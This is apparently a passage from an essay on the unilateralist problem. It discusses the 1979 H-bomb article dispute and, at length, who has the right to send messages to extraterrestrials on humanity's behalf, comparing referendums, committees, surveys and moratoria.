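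People still disagree about the article's effects. Today in Civil Liberties History's *H-Bomb "Secret" Explodes* states that no authority has since claimed that the article revealed the secret. In The Christian Science Monitor's *A bomb that backfired*, a reviewer of Morland's later book thought Morland might have done his own cause a "monstrous disservice". Even if the article did no harm, this wouldn't show he had the right to take the risk. No emergency excused it either, since nuclear secrecy had lasted for decades and the staff could have campaigned against it without printing the mechanism in the April issue.

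### Messages to possible extraterrestrials

Some scientists and enthusiasts send radio messages into space, hoping another civilisation will receive them. Anyone with a powerful enough transmitter can do this, and nobody can call a message back. *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020) defends the practice but still accepts that there is a risk, even if slight, of individuals deciding the course of history for everyone.

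Opinions about the danger of sending messages to extraterrestrials differ widely. *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (2022) describes supporters who think a message adds no danger because life on Earth is already easy to detect, or that the possible benefits outweigh a tiny risk. Some opponents only want senders to choose the contents carefully, while others want a moratorium until there is worldwide agreement.

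In most unilateralist situations, research can at least narrow such disagreements. *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018) argues that it can't for signals sent into space, because only discovering extraterrestrials would show how they might respond. If so, nobody is competent to judge the main risk. Astronomers can calculate how far a signal will travel, but their guess about who might answer is little better than anyone else's. This strengthens the case for asking the people who would bear the consequences instead of leaving the decision to experts.

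The earliest messages to extraterrestrials came from small groups. Three people designed the plaques on the Pioneer spacecraft in the early 1970s, in about three weeks. About four people composed the 1974 Arecibo radio message, and a committee of six selected the images and music for the 1977 Voyager records, although NASA rejected some of its choices. Later projects involved many more people. In 2008, half a million users of the social network Bebo helped choose the contents of a message, and a 2016 European Space Agency message included 3,775 contributions from around the world.

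These figures come from Hatfield and Trueblood, who see a trend towards wider consultation. But the public mostly helped decide what the messages said. Someone who thought nobody should send one couldn't express that view by voting for a different text. Hatfield and Trueblood make a similar point about referendums, where whoever sets the question has a lot of power over the result.

Existing rules leave most questions about who can decide for humanity unsettled. In 1989 the International Academy of Astronautics adopted principles under which nobody should reply to an extraterrestrial signal before "appropriate international consultations", but it left the procedure for those consultations to a later agreement. The principles are voluntary, and this one doesn't cover messages sent before anyone has found a signal. In 2015 a group of experts called for worldwide discussion before anyone sends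 any message, but they didn't explain who should take part or how the discussion would reach a decision. Work on a new version of the principles was still under way in 2025, according to *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (2025).

Hatfield and Trueblood compare several ways of deciding. A committee of scientists could act quickly but might include only a narrow range of people. The United Nations would bring in governments, though many are undemocratic. A worldwide referendum would be difficult but perhaps possible, since more than 614 million people voted in India's 2019 election. A citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen at random to reflect the population, would be cheaper but would leave most people without a vote. They conclude that no single method is enough.

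A September 2019 survey asked 2,000 British adults how they would vote in a worldwide referendum on answering a message from extraterrestrials. 56% said they would vote to make contact and 13% said they would vote against it. A majority vote among these people would favour replying. A rule requiring everyone's consent would forbid it, since 13% of British adults is more than six million people. The survey covered only one country and asked about replying to a signal, so it gives little support to anyone who wants to send the first message on humanity's behalf.

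Future people also have a stake. A message sent in 2017 was aimed at a planet 12.4 light years away, so even an immediate reply would arrive almost 25 years after the message left. Many of the people who would have to deal with that reply were children or not yet born in 2017. For far more distant targets, everyone who sent the message would be dead before a reply could arrive.

The argument that doing nothing is also a decision has some force here. If research can't settle the danger, a moratorium "until we know more" could last until somebody finds extraterrestrials, which may never happen. *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* therefore objects that such a moratorium is in effect a ban. People who want a ban should openly defend it as a choice about how much risk to accept. They could also give it a fixed term, after which a representative body would have to decide again.

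There is no emergency that would excuse sending a message without asking. Nobody is known to be waiting for one, and a delay of ten years would be short compared with the time a signal spends travelling. Cooper (2017), in *METI*, discusses a calculation that the 2017 message would be too weak to be heard at its target, and asks whether this leaves time to look for a consensus. A reply to a real signal could be more urgent, so Hatfield and Trueblood want the worldwide discussion to happen in advance.

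Observatories could treat a proposed message like any other request to use their equipment and have a few scientists review it. *Freelancing an Interstellar Message* (Centauri Dreams, 2016) argues that the question needs a much wider discussion. Reviewers can judge whether a transmission is technically sound, but they have no more authority than the sender to accept a risk for everyone else. Private transmitters might also escape review.

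Nautilus' *We Better Think Twice About What We Say to ET* separates the danger of sending messages from the question of whether any one group should speak for the species. Even a perfectly safe message could raise the question of legitimacy, but speaking for others without permission would then be a fairly minor wrong, and senders could avoid it by making clear that they speak only for themselves. That disclaimer doesn't help if the message is dangerous, because a hostile civilisation that received it would learn where everyone else lives too.
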